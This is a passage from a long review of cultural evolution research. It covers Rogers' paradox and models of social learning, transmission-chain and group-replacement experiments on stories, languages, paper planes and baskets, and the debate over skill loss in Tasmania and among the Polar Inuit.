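With *u* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, the first copiers earn 0.9 while individual learners earn 0.8. Copying spreads until only 44% still learn individually, and by then everyone earns 0.8, the same as before copying existed. This result is known as Rogers' paradox, because copying spreads by benefiting the copier but leaves the population no better off. If the share of individual learners fell to 10%, copiers would earn only 0.47.

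A more stable world wouldn't raise the average payoff either. With *u* = 0.01, only 4% need to learn individually, but the average payoff is still 0.8, because copiers multiply until copying no longer has an advantage. The average payoff depends only on how much individual learning reduces the learner's payoff. Le applies the same reasoning to lineages of language models and the people who write their training data.

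The population could do better with fewer copiers. If 70% learned individually, copiers would earn 0.86 and the average would be 0.82. But each individual learner could then gain by switching to copying, and the gain would disappear as more of them switched. Individual learners produce information that everyone can use, but producing it lowers only their own earnings. Rogers concluded that if human culture does benefit people, something his model leaves out must explain why.

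### Copying that includes a check

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that the paradox persists if copying only saves the copier the effort of learning individually. Copying raises the average payoff only if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, credit Boyd and Richerson with two ways this can happen. People can switch between copying and learning individually, or improve what they have copied so that the next generation starts from a better version.

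Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed the critical social learner, who copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In Rogers' world, a population of such learners would always end up with the right behaviour. A reshuffle happens in 10% of generations, and half of reshuffles leave the world unchanged, so on average 5% of copies fail. Even if each failure reduces the learner's payoff by the full 0.2, the average payoff is 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, compared with 0.8 in Rogers' model. Individual learning falls from 44% of all learning to 5%.

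This calculation assumes that checking does not reduce the payoff. If each check reduces it by *k*, the average payoff falls to 0.99 − *k*. Someone who skipped the check would get 0.9, since everyone in the previous generation had the right behaviour and only a reshuffle could make the copied behaviour wrong. People therefore have a reason to check only if *k* is below 0.09. Above that, those who skip the check do better, and unchecked copying can spread again. If checking reduced the payoff as much as learning does, the average would be 0.79, and the population would be slightly better off without copying.

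Critical social learning works when it is much easier to check an answer than to find one. This is often true of practical skills. A fisherman can see whether a knot holds without being able to invent a better one. It is less often true of medicine or farming, where the result may take months to appear and have many possible causes.

Enquist and colleagues found that critical social learning always outperforms pure copying and usually outperforms pure individual learning. Once it is common, it also resists replacement by other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment varies greatly, or copying takes much more effort than individual learning. The success rate of individual learning has little effect.

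The advantage is less certain when people learn mainly from their neighbours. Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a square grid, each of whom could copy one of the eight nearest. Pure copying raised average fitness in some conditions, but in others it spread even though it pushed average fitness below that of a population of individual learners, which is worse than Rogers' result. Critical social learners and individuals who copied only after failing to learn for themselves could solve both this problem and Rogers' paradox. But in some conditions random copiers outcompeted both, so a strategy that would make everyone better off doesn't necessarily spread. The paradox also appears in simulations where improvements can accumulate, and the strategies that solve it for a single behaviour don't always evolve there.

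### The social learning strategies tournament

Modellers usually compare a few strategies of their own choosing and may overlook the best one. To avoid this, Luke Rendell and colleagues held an open computer tournament and published the results in 2010. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for surviving in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round, an individual could try to discover a new behaviour, observe others, or perform a behaviour it already knew. Only performing a behaviour earned a payoff, and observers sometimes made mistakes. Individuals with higher payoffs left more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

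The most successful strategies in the tournament copied nearly all the time, although most theory at the time had predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win. They did so even though discovering a behaviour took no longer than observing one. The winner, *discountmachine*, hardly ever tried to discover anything, and it gave less weight to older information. Le concludes that successful strategies copied most of the time but also copied well.

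Copying succeeded in the tournament because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who watched them saw behaviours that had already done well. Performing a behaviour also revealed its current payoff, so the tournament had a great deal of testing against the environment despite very little individual discovery. In Rogers' model, by contrast, copiers take a random person's behaviour and have no way to drop it if it fails. Whether knowledge improves therefore depends less on the proportion that people copy than on how often someone uses it in a way that could reveal a mistake, and whether others copy from those who have done so.

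### Copying the majority

Conformist copying means adopting the most common behaviour more often than its share of the population would suggest. It does not test whether the behaviour works, though it can look like a check because the learner compares several people before choosing. Suppose each learner looks at three random people and does what most of them do. If a share *x* of the population uses a method, the share in the next generation is 3*x*² − 2*x*³, however well the method works. A method used by 40% of people falls to 35% after one generation and below 3% after five.

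Conformity can still make a learner more accurate if other people have done the testing. If three people investigate independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if all three copied the same teacher, their agreement adds nothing to what the teacher knew. Conformity can pool the results of earlier tests but can't add new results. It also hinders improvement, because a better method is rare when someone first invents it. As Le notes, conformist learners copy rare variants at a lower rate than those variants occur in the population, which erodes the variation that selective copying needs.

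### Traditions that last without faithful copying

According to cultural attraction theory, which Dan Sperber developed with Nicolas Claidière and others, a tradition can last for centuries without having passed many tests or been copied with care. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, explain the theory with the story of Cinderella. Hardly anyone repeats the story word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother survive. Each teller rebuilds the story from memory, and people tend to rebuild it in similar ways because some details are easier to remember or touch on familiar concerns. Sperber calls the versions that retellings drift towards attractors. Olivier Morin looked for such tendencies in historical records and found that portrait painters came to favour sitters who look straight at the viewer.

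Sperber concludes that selection explains less of culture than researchers such as Boyd, Richerson and Henrich suppose, because selection needs accurate copying, which he thinks is rare. Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that how accurately people copy depends on what they are copying. Parents naming a baby copy an existing name exactly, whereas people who pass on a folk tale mostly reconstruct it. The answer can also depend on the level of detail, since the plot of a story may survive while its wording changes completely. Acerbi and Mesoudi regard the balance between copying and reconstruction as a question for experiments and historical data, and see no real conflict between the two schools.

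Griffiths and Kalish's chain behaves much as Sperber describes, with the prior as the source of attraction. In the fishing village, the majority view remains that fish bite at dawn for as long as the chain lasts, even if they bite at dusk. Other villages with the same prior would arrive at the same majority view without any contact. So a tradition's age or its independent appearance in several places is not good evidence that it is true, unless people's shared leanings can be ruled out as the cause.

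Attraction can also make a tradition more accurate. Claidière and colleagues count anything that pulls changes in one direction as a factor of attraction, including the environment. By that definition, a hunter who keeps adjusting a bow until it shoots well is moving towards an attractor. Acerbi and Mesoudi prefer a narrower definition, because the broad one covers every kind of directional change in culture. Boyd and Richerson's term "guided variation" has the same ambiguity, since it covers both a person who changes a practice after trying it out and one who changes it because another version seems more sensible. If everyone makes the same change, the population converges on it in both cases, but only trying the new version can reveal that it doesn't work.

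## Laboratory experiments with people

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, ran the classic experiments on how stories change when people reconstruct them from memory. One person read a story and later wrote it out, a second person read that version and later wrote it out, and so on. Psychologists call this design a transmission chain. Only the first person saw the original, and the others had no way to find out that their version was wrong.

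The stories in Bartlett's experiments became much shorter as people passed them on, losing most of their details until only the gist remained. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, add that the changes were systematic. Bartlett's English participants could make no sense of the supernatural events in Native American folk tales, so they left them out or replaced them with more familiar ones.

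In his 1932 book *Remembering*, Bartlett concluded that memory is hardly ever exact. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that his evidence supports only a weaker claim. He chose folk tales partly because he expected them to change. His participants wrote alone instead of telling the story to an audience, and he admitted that the conditions "very greatly favour abbreviation". In 1923 he had described the stories told within a group as remarkably persistent, sometimes down to the wording. Later experimenters found that people recalled a familiar urban myth, the Vanishing Hitchhiker, better over five retellings than Bartlett's "The War of the Ghosts". A story therefore loses less in a chain of retellings when it already fits what the people in the chain expect.

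The losses come from passing material between people as well as from forgetting. *Bartlett revisited* compared chains of people with individuals who recalled the same list of words several times. The individuals remembered about as many words at the end as at the start, while the chains lost words at every link. Both also falsely recalled related words that were not on the list. The number of these false memories stayed steady, so they made up a growing share of what the chains passed on.

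Copying errors can also accumulate without any direction. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes an experiment in which people resized a picture of a stone handaxe to match the previous person's version. The average size across many chains didn't change, but the chains drifted apart, because people can't see size differences smaller than about 3%. When people made clay figurines by hand, the error was about 8% for experts and 15% for everyone else. The typical deviation from independent errors like these grows with the square root of the number of copies, so after 100 copies it is ten times as large as after one.

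Most material drifts in a particular direction as people pass it along a chain. They keep negative information better than positive information, and gossip better than facts that aren't about people. *Trade-offs* found that large language models show many of the same preferences when they summarise the same texts, so passing a story back and forth between people and models would probably not cancel them out.

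### Languages that somebody has to use

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran their chains with an artificial language instead of a story. Its 27 meanings were pictures of three shapes in three colours, each making one of three movements. Each participant studied the words for about half of the pictures, then named all 27, guessing the words they hadn't studied. A word was therefore most likely to survive if people could guess it from the others.

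Under plain copying, the languages lost words because one word came to cover many pictures. One chain ended up with a single word for everything that moved horizontally, whatever its shape or colour. Such a language is easy to learn but of little use for telling someone which picture you mean.

When the experimenters filtered out ambiguous words, the languages became learnable in a different way. In one chain, the beginning of a word came to indicate the colour, the middle the shape and the end the movement. Someone who had learned these parts could name a picture they had never seen. The participants were only trying to repeat what they had learned, and none of them had set out to design such a system.

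The filter that deleted ambiguous words was artificial, so Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, replaced it with conversation. Pairs of people learned a language and used it to pick out pictures for each other, and a new pair then learned from what they had said. These languages also developed regular parts. When the same pair kept talking without newcomers, they kept separate words for separate pictures, but the words had no shared structure because the two people could remember them individually. Structure therefore needed both newcomers and conversation.

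When a partner picks the wrong picture, the speaker learns that a word has failed, so conversation is a kind of environmental test, but it tests only whether two people agree on what words mean. Any word for a blue square will do if both people use it, and two people can understand each other perfectly while discussing a cure that doesn't work. Adding communication to a chain therefore keeps its language usable without making its claims about the world more accurate.

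### Groups that replace their members

In the second main design, a small group works on a task while the experimenters replace its members one at a time. After a few replacements nobody from the original group is left, so anything that survives must have passed from earlier members to newcomers.

Jacobs and Campbell used this design in 1961 to see how long a false belief would last. A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move by a few centimetres. The experimenters planted people in each group who greatly exaggerated the movement, then replaced them one by one with ordinary participants, who heard the others' estimates but also saw the light themselves. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the exaggeration lasted four or five generations after the last planted member left, and then the estimates returned to normal. In 1977 Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment with instructions that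 described the group as an organisation, and newcomers copied the false estimates significantly more faithfully.

Experiments with chains of people can also show improvement. In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) ran twenty chains of ten people each. Ten chains built paper planes, and the other ten built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person watched others for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, so two people were usually building while two watched. They could talk, and the experimenters kept all the earlier planes or towers on display with their scores.

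The first planes flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. The first towers averaged 33.5 centimetres and the tenth 53.3, but this difference was only just significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which looks for change in one direction. Designs were more similar within chains than between them, as expected if people were copying. Later designs from different chains also resembled each other more than earlier ones did, which suggests that some designs work better and that separate groups found them.

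Stories lose content as they pass along a chain of people, while planes improve, even though the people are much the same. The plane builders had a clear goal, a tape measure and the chance to try something new. The experiment can't show which of these conditions mattered because all three were present together. It also didn't compare the groups with people working alone, and Mesoudi and Whiten warned that without this comparison it is hard to be sure the groups made anything a single person couldn't.

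### How much teaching is needed

*Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution* (Caldwell and Millen, 2009) reports another paper-plane experiment, with 700 people in 70 groups. Depending on the group, people could watch others build, receive teaching, or examine the finished planes (emulation). Each of these was enough for the planes to improve, although many researchers had thought that only imitation (copying someone's actions) or teaching could be accurate enough for culture to accumulate.

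Paper planes are an easy case, because most people have made one before and the folds show how to make another. Wasielewski (2014), in *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, had groups build weight-bearing devices from reeds and clay. The devices improved when people could watch others build, but not when they saw only the finished devices. However, Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, point out that nobody told the people who saw only finished devices how well those devices had worked, so the lack of test results, rather than the lack of a demonstration, may explain why they did not improve.

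Zwirner and Thornton gave 190 participants five minutes and 13 kinds of everyday material to make a basket that would carry as much rice as possible over five metres. Ten people worked alone and made six baskets each. The others formed chains of six people, with ten chains for each of three ways of learning: examining earlier baskets and hearing how much they had carried, watching people build, or receiving spoken advice from someone who had already built one.

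The baskets carried more rice over the generations in all four conditions, with no significant difference between conditions. People who saw only finished baskets copied the materials least faithfully, but their baskets improved about as much as the others. When people knew how the previous basket had performed, they changed more of its materials if it had done badly. Unfaithful copying did little harm here because people were mainly discarding what hadn't worked.

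Knowing how much the earlier baskets had carried can't fully explain the improvement, though, because the people who watched others build also improved without being told this. Zwirner and Thornton think the improvement came partly from people's ability to work out how an object was made and why it holds together.

Teaching did have one clear advantage, in that fewer baskets broke. Leaving out the first basket in each series, only one of the 50 baskets in the teaching chains broke, compared with 10 when people watched, 14 when they examined finished baskets and 15 when they worked alone. Six of the ten best final baskets also came from teaching chains. Recording only the average weight of rice would have missed much of this benefit.

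Teaching helps more when a skill is harder. In Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson's *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2017), contact with an experienced partner helped people tie the most complicated knots, but for simpler knots it helped no more than seeing a finished knot. In another experiment, each chain of learners began with an expert maker of stone tools. Spoken teaching helped beginners, but watching someone make the tools or examining finished ones didn't. No chain improved on the expert, though, and teaching only slowed the decline. The skill was so difficult and the time so short that presumably no learner got close enough to the teacher's level to surpass it by luck or experiment, as a few learners must in Henrich's model.

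Young children can also learn from a finished object. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (2017), Reindl, Apperly and colleagues asked 73 children aged four to six to build a tall tower from sticks and modelling clay. Children who saw no example built towers averaging 17.8 centimetres. Those who first watched an adult build a three-legged tower averaged 28.1 centimetres, and those who saw only the finished tower averaged 28.6. Only four children copied the full three-legged design, so most of those who saw a tower had learned something useful without reproducing it.

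Teaching can also discourage exploration. Burdett, Dean and Ronfard (2017), in *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, describe an experiment in which children who had been taught one function of a new toy discovered fewer of its other functions than children who hadn't. They argue that people avoid this by teaching mostly what is hard to learn alone and by signalling when a learner is free to change something. Spontaneous teaching is fairly uncommon. In one experiment, 35 children spent 150 minutes with a puzzle box, and the researchers counted only 23 instances of teaching.

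### More people to learn from

Henrich's model predicts that larger groups should keep and improve skills more easily. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with a computer game in which groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people designed arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups lost less of what they started with and improved it more often. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues ran two experiments, one on image editing and one on knot tying. They compared chains with one person per generation to chains with five, each of whom could learn from all five people in the generation before. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the chains with five did markedly better.

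Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) noted in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* that participants in both studies could see the scores and then look only at the best example. Larger groups may have done better because people could ignore most of the other members. An earlier experiment with paper planes, in which everyone had to look at every plane, found no benefit from seeing more planes. But participants had the same total time however many planes they had to study, which put the larger groups at a disadvantage.

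Fay and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 543 students to separate the effect of group size from that of filtering. In the chains, each person was given one, two or four planes from the previous generation and had to study all of them, including bad ones. They had 90 seconds with each plane and a note of how far it had flown, then five minutes to build their own. Of the 543 students, 31 worked alone instead of in chains and studied their own previous plane each time.

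| What each builder studied | Number of chains | Change in flight distance, first to eighth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Own previous plane | 31 (one person each) | +1.38 m |
| One plane | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two planes | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four planes | 8 | −0.23 m |

The small changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Larger groups did have better material to learn from, since the best of four first planes usually flew farther than the best of two. People in every condition also copied successful planes more closely than unsuccessful ones. But the more planes they studied, the less closely they copied any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that four designs with their scores were too much to hold in mind. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

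Even the chains that improved did no better than people working alone, though Fay and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because each lone learner built eight planes, while each person in a chain built only one. The chains' improvement was also much smaller than the 4.9 metres in Caldwell and Millen's first experiment. In that experiment, people could watch the builders and talk to them, whereas Fay's participants saw only finished planes and threw their own while seated.

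In a published letter, J. P. Martens objected that people outside the laboratory choose whom to study, for example by prestige, which would let a large group benefit from its variety. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, in *Reply to Martens*, call this plausible but say that their experiment deliberately left such cues out. They suggest that people could also avoid overload by learning from one person at a time within a larger network, or by using writing to reduce the demands on memory. They add that greater variety also exposes people to worse examples, and they leave open the possibility that larger populations don't help at all.

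Martens and Fay agree on the main point, that a large group offers better examples but learners need a way to find them. Similarly, in Vaesen's simulations, the benefit of population size nearly disappeared when learners chose whom to copy at random. Language experiments support learning from one person at a time. Fay and colleagues cite studies in which larger groups, whose members talked in pairs, developed communication systems that worked better and were easier for newcomers to learn. Each person had only one alternative to judge at a time and could adopt it if it was better.

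When people can easily find the best available solution, copying it raises performance at first but can also eliminate alternatives that the group needs for later improvements. In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd gave groups of equal size a computer task that rewarded combining different lines of work. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's solutions, while others were divided into subgroups with limited contact. People in the fully connected groups soon copied the same successful solution, and the variety disappeared. The partly connected groups kept more approaches in use and eventually produced complex solutions that no fully connected group found.

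In a 1955 experiment, groups whose members never moved produced more new interpretations of ink blots than groups that exchanged members. But an ink blot has no right answer, so the experiment measured only variety. A new idea for a tool is useful only if it works and reaches the people who could build on it, so isolation isn't always better.

### Improvement without understanding

In 2019 Derex and colleagues tested whether a design could keep improving when people didn't understand why it worked. Participants in chains of five adjusted a movable weight on each of a wheel's four spokes, aiming to get the wheel down a sloping track as fast as possible. Each person had five tries and inherited the settings and results of the previous person's last two. Two things affect the wheel's speed. It is easier to set spinning when the weights are close to the centre, and an uneven arrangement can give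 it a push at the start.

The wheels became faster over the generations, but the participants' understanding didn't improve. Later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This didn't speed up progress, because most people wrote about only one of the two effects. Those who inherited such a theory concentrated on that effect and explored the other less.

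The learners in Beppu and Griffiths's model passed on the probability of every hypothesis, but the people in the wheel experiment passed on only one simple theory. A record of what someone tried and how well it worked may therefore be more useful to a successor than that person's explanation.

François Osiurak and colleagues argue that understanding matters more than this, because people improve tools through technical reasoning, the ability to think through how physical objects act on each other. In 2021 they published a partial replication of the wheel experiment in which, unlike in the original, understanding increased as the wheels got faster. Neither experiment proves that understanding causes the improvement, since people who inherit a faster wheel also have a better example to learn from. The original does show that people can improve a design while holding incomplete theories about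 it, as long as they can measure the result.

Selective copying can also preserve methods that are hard to learn. Bill Thompson and colleagues showed this in 2022 with 3,450 people in 20 populations, each lasting 12 generations. Participants had to put a hidden sequence in order by comparing two items at a time. A few discovered efficient procedures that computer scientists already knew. These complex procedures often survived when people could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, they frequently died out, and populations drifted towards procedures that were easier to pass on but worked less well, much as the unfiltered language chains had drifted towards ambiguous words.

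In an experiment reported in 2025, Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether chains of people would keep a strategy that a machine had found. People learned the strategy and passed it on, and the population could preserve it after the machine was gone. The researchers conclude that this requires a strategy that people can learn but are unlikely to find themselves, and that is clearly better than what they already do. The last condition again depends on people being able to see the result.

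People don't always copy as selectively as they could. In experiments on conformity by Charles Efferson and colleagues, about 70% of participants gave extra weight to the majority's choice and earned more as a result, while about 30% ignored it. People seem to use prestige as a substitute for better information. *Trade-offs* reports that participants followed prestigious people only when prestige indicated success and they couldn't see the scores.

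Flexible copying also helps explain why real groups can escape Rogers' paradox. Tatsuya Kameda and Daisuke Nakanishi had groups guess which of two places a rabbit was hiding in, either by searching or by copying others. In their first experiment, the groups settled into a mixture of searchers and copiers, as Rogers' model predicts. In the second, groups that could copy did better than people who could only search. Mesoudi and Whiten explain that participants searched when searching was accurate and copied when it wasn't, whereas the copiers in Rogers' model never switch to searching.

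### Chains compared with people working alone

By one definition, a chain shows cumulative culture if its results improve from one generation to the next. A stricter definition also requires the chain to produce something that an individual couldn't produce alone. Some critics argue that, for this comparison, the individual should get as much time as the whole chain, which would be 100 minutes if four people work for 25 minutes each.

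*Trade-offs* reports a direct test with 570 students. They played a computer game in which they combined materials to make tools, used the tools to obtain and decorate logs, and stacked the logs into a totem pole that earned points. Some formed 53 chains of four, with each person playing for 25 minutes. Others worked in groups of two or four, or alone for either one 50-minute session or four 25-minute sessions on separate days. Anyone starting a new session received the recipes for everything made so far but had to rebuild the items.

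The chains improved with every generation, but people who worked alone over four days did far better. By their fourth session, they needed only 3.2 minutes to rebuild their earlier work, even though they had more to rebuild than the fourth person in a chain. That person needed 8.7 minutes, or 35% of the session, up from 20% for the second person. If that share kept growing at the same rate, new learners would spend the whole session catching up after about a dozen generations, and progress would stop.

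The automatic record passed on every successful recipe without error, but the chains still lost some of what each person knew. A newcomer hadn't practised and had no record of the combinations that failed, while people who worked alone got faster with repetition and remembered at least some of their failures.

People working in a group at the same time repeated each other's work. In groups of four, 34% of the combinations a person tried were new to the group, compared with 39% for the fourth person in a chain. People who worked alone for 50 minutes without a break slowed down, from about 210 combinations in the first half to 176 in the second. Giving one person all of a chain's time changes both practice and motivation, so comparing that person with a chain doesn't isolate the effect of learning from others.

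This weakens the laboratory evidence for the claim that culture exceeds what individuals can do, but it doesn't refute the claim, because nobody can work alone for the combined lifetimes of ten generations. *Trade-offs* acknowledges that an experiment lasting minutes or hours can't test what one isolated person could achieve in a lifetime.

### What short tasks leave out

In most of the tool-making experiments, participants got an accurate result within moments. Caldwell and Millen measured a plane as soon as it landed, and a tower after it had stood for 30 seconds. A 30-second test can't show whether the tower would stand for a week. The broken rice baskets suggest how much this can matter, because the teaching chains' main advantage was durability. Builders of real houses and boats may not discover a weakness for years, and others may copy it in the meantime.

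Participants also knew what they were trying to improve, and the experimenters measured it with a single score. A farming method, by contrast, has to produce food in good years and bad ones without ruining the soil, and people may disagree about how much each of these matters. Most of the tasks also stayed the same throughout the session, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when knowledge goes out of date. For example, a chain that has learned to make a good plane for still air might have to discard the design in a strong wind.

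The university students in these experiments had also folded paper and carried things in containers all their lives, so they could draw on that experience if the previous person's example was poor. A skill that seems to survive low-fidelity copying may survive because each newcomer can partly reinvent it. Newcomers are much less likely to reinvent a kayak or a surgical technique. In the flint-knapping chains, where beginners had no such experience, performance got worse along the chain even with teaching.

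Slow decay would also be hard to detect in so few generations. If each copy reduced performance by 2%, the nine copies in one of Caldwell and Millen's chains would reduce it by about 17%, roughly the statistical uncertainty in the average distance of their tenth planes. After fifty generations at the same rate, only 36% of the original performance would remain.

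## Archaeology and ethnography of isolated populations

Laboratory transmission chains rarely last more than a dozen generations, whereas archaeologists can follow a population's tools for hundreds. Isolated populations are especially informative because people who lose a skill can't relearn it from their neighbours. Excavations can show when a tool disappeared, but seldom why.

A tool can disappear in three main ways. In failed copying, each generation makes it a little worse until it is no longer worth making. In a sudden loss of experts, the few people who know how to make it die before they have taught anyone. In sensible abandonment, people stop making it because it no longer repays the effort, perhaps because the prey has gone or another tool does the job better. Only the first two are decay, and each of the three should leave different evidence:

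| Why the tool disappeared | Its quality beforehand | What else changed | If outsiders bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed copying | Falls over many generations | The population or its outside contacts shrank, and other hard skills got worse | People adopt it once somebody teaches them |
| Sudden loss of experts | Stays high until the end | Many people died, and several skills stopped at about the same time | People adopt it once somebody teaches them |
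| Sensible abandonment | Stays high while the number of tools falls | The climate, the prey or the alternatives changed | People show little interest unless conditions have changed again |

### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land connection and left a strait 200 kilometres wide. Tasmanian Aboriginal people then lived apart from the mainland for some ten thousand years, until European explorers began arriving in the 18th century. They survived colonisation and live in Tasmania today. Outsiders produced most written descriptions of their earlier way of life, including the journals that George Augustus Robinson kept from 1829 to 1834. The *Westlake papers* record Ernest Westlake's interviews with descendants of Aboriginal women between 1908 and 1910.

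Henrich based his argument that Tasmanians lost skills largely on the work of the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who excavated caves at Rocky Cape on the north-west coast. Seven thousand years ago, people there left behind three stone tools for every bone tool. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was 15 to one. Henrich adds that the bone tools also declined in variety and quality. They disappeared entirely about 3,500 years ago, after at least 14,000 years of use in Tasmania.

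Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island at about the same time, by 3,800 years ago. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish had probably supplied about a fifth of the meat that Tasmanians ate. European visitors reported that Tasmanians were surprised at how many fish the visitors caught and refused to eat any, although they readily accepted other gifts.

When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across Bass Strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including barbed fishing spears, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. Tasmanian stone tools, however, had improved during the isolation. They became smaller and finer, and people made them from stone that came from farther away. Henrich's equation predicts this mixture of loss and improvement when the number of learners falls.

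The comparison with the mainland can't show how much Tasmanians lost, because they may never have had some of these tools. At Bass Point on the mainland, for example, people probably switched from fishing spears to shell hooks long after the sea had cut Tasmania off. Such differences suggest that a small population accumulates new tools more slowly, which also fits the model, but only evidence from within Tasmania can show decay.

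The timing is also consistent with other explanations. At least 6,500 years, or about 260 generations of 25 years, passed between the flooding of the land bridge and the last bone tools. Skill could decline that slowly if each generation lost only slightly more through copying than it gained through selection. But the climate also changed during that time, and the animals people hunted may have changed too.

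### Did Tasmanians lose skills or stop needing them?

Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that Tasmanians' tools were sufficient for their needs. He thought skills are more likely to disappear because people change how they get food or adopt different technology than because they lack experts to imitate. Other archaeologists had proposed specific reasons for the loss of skills. One thought that seals and mutton birds made fishing a poor use of time, and another that grease and ochre protected people from the weather better than clothing did.

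Henrich tested these explanations against Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is farther from the equator than Tasmania and has similarly cold winds. The Yahgan and Ona people there also hunted seals and birds, but they fished with lines, nets and barbed spears. They wore sewn capes and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools. A cold, wet coast alone therefore doesn't explain why people would give up fishing, bone tools and sewn clothing. The comparison doesn't rule out a more local reason, such as a change in what Tasmanians could catch.

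Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) raised a more damaging objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end against a rough surface. After Tasmanians stopped making bone points, they still wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mined ochre, and made necklaces from pierced shells. They also learned a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. If failed copying removes the hardest skills first, bone points should have outlasted many of these other skills.

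This objection is strong for bone points but weaker for the rest of the toolkit. Bone lasts in the ground much better than skin, wood or plant fibre, so archaeologists would probably not detect the loss of a net or a cloak. The two sides also disagree about the skills that survived. Vaesen and colleagues call the bark canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women often pulled as they swam alongside.

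In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) left most of the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, but pointed out that a tool has to be judged together with the other skills it belongs to. Wear marks suggest that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. At the time of European contact, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins tied at the shoulder, while people in southern mainland Australia wore possum-skin cloaks. If Tasmanians had first lost the harder skill of making fitted clothing through failed copying, they would have had less use for the easily made bone point, and abandoning it would have been sensible.

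The same evidence can also be explained without any failure. Fitted clothing may have been essential during the last ice age and unnecessary afterwards, in which case people had no reason to keep making the clothes or the points. Dates for the clothing would help decide between these explanations, but skin garments seldom survive.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a decline in skill would make people give up a tool. If a disease killed part of a population and the survivors caught 90 fish a day with their nets instead of 100, they might keep using nets because they had fewer people to feed, or they might practise more. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools stop working altogether when one part fails, so someone who can't make a bowstring has no use for a good bow. This argument is reasonable for bows and nets, but it doesn't apply well to a bone point, which has only one part.

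Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, gave another argument against the idea that Tasmanians sensibly abandoned bone tools. He argued that people can't know a tool is too much trouble to learn unless they try. If each generation had tried and given up, archaeologists should find many unfinished or badly made bone tools in later Tasmanian sites, and they don't. But people who still knew how to make bone points could have stopped without any such trials, and their children would have had no reason to start. The lack of badly made tools is also a problem for Henrich's own view that the skill was lost through failed copying, which should have produced many of them before the skill disappeared.

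Measuring bone points from successive layers would be more useful than counting them, because a fall in numbers fits either explanation. Failed copying would be much more likely if the later points were also blunter, less regular or easier to break while people still used them for the same tasks. It would be hard to defend if the last points were as good as the first.

Some archaeologists think that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, so Tasmanians may never have fished much. Henrich replies that seal bones continue to appear in the later layers, while fish bones don't. The refusal to eat fish shows that people no longer wanted it, but a food taboo can spread by copying whether or not it benefits anyone. Tasmanians did take up other new practices quickly. After Europeans introduced dogs, hunting with them soon spread across the island.

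### The Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, live in north-west Greenland beside the North Water, an area of sea that stays open when the water around it freezes. They now number about 750. According to *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018), their ancestors brought kayaks, large skin boats and dog sledges to the region between about 1200 and 1400. So the Inughuit once had kayaks, but it is unclear whether Tasmanians ever had many of the tools they lacked.

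In *The Cultural Niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich attributed the Inughuit's loss of kayaks, bows and fish spears to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people who knew how to make them. They reported that explorers who visited in 1853 and 1861 found the Inughuit without these tools, and that Inuit from elsewhere reintroduced them from about 1862.

Such a loss is plausible in a small population where only a few people have a skill. Suppose that only five people, all old, know how to build a kayak, and that their deaths are independent. An epidemic that kills 40% of the population regardless of age has a 1% chance of killing all five. If it kills 80% of old people, the chance is 33%. With 20 old experts instead of five, that chance falls to about 1%. The risk therefore depends on both how many experts there are and how many younger people they have already taught.

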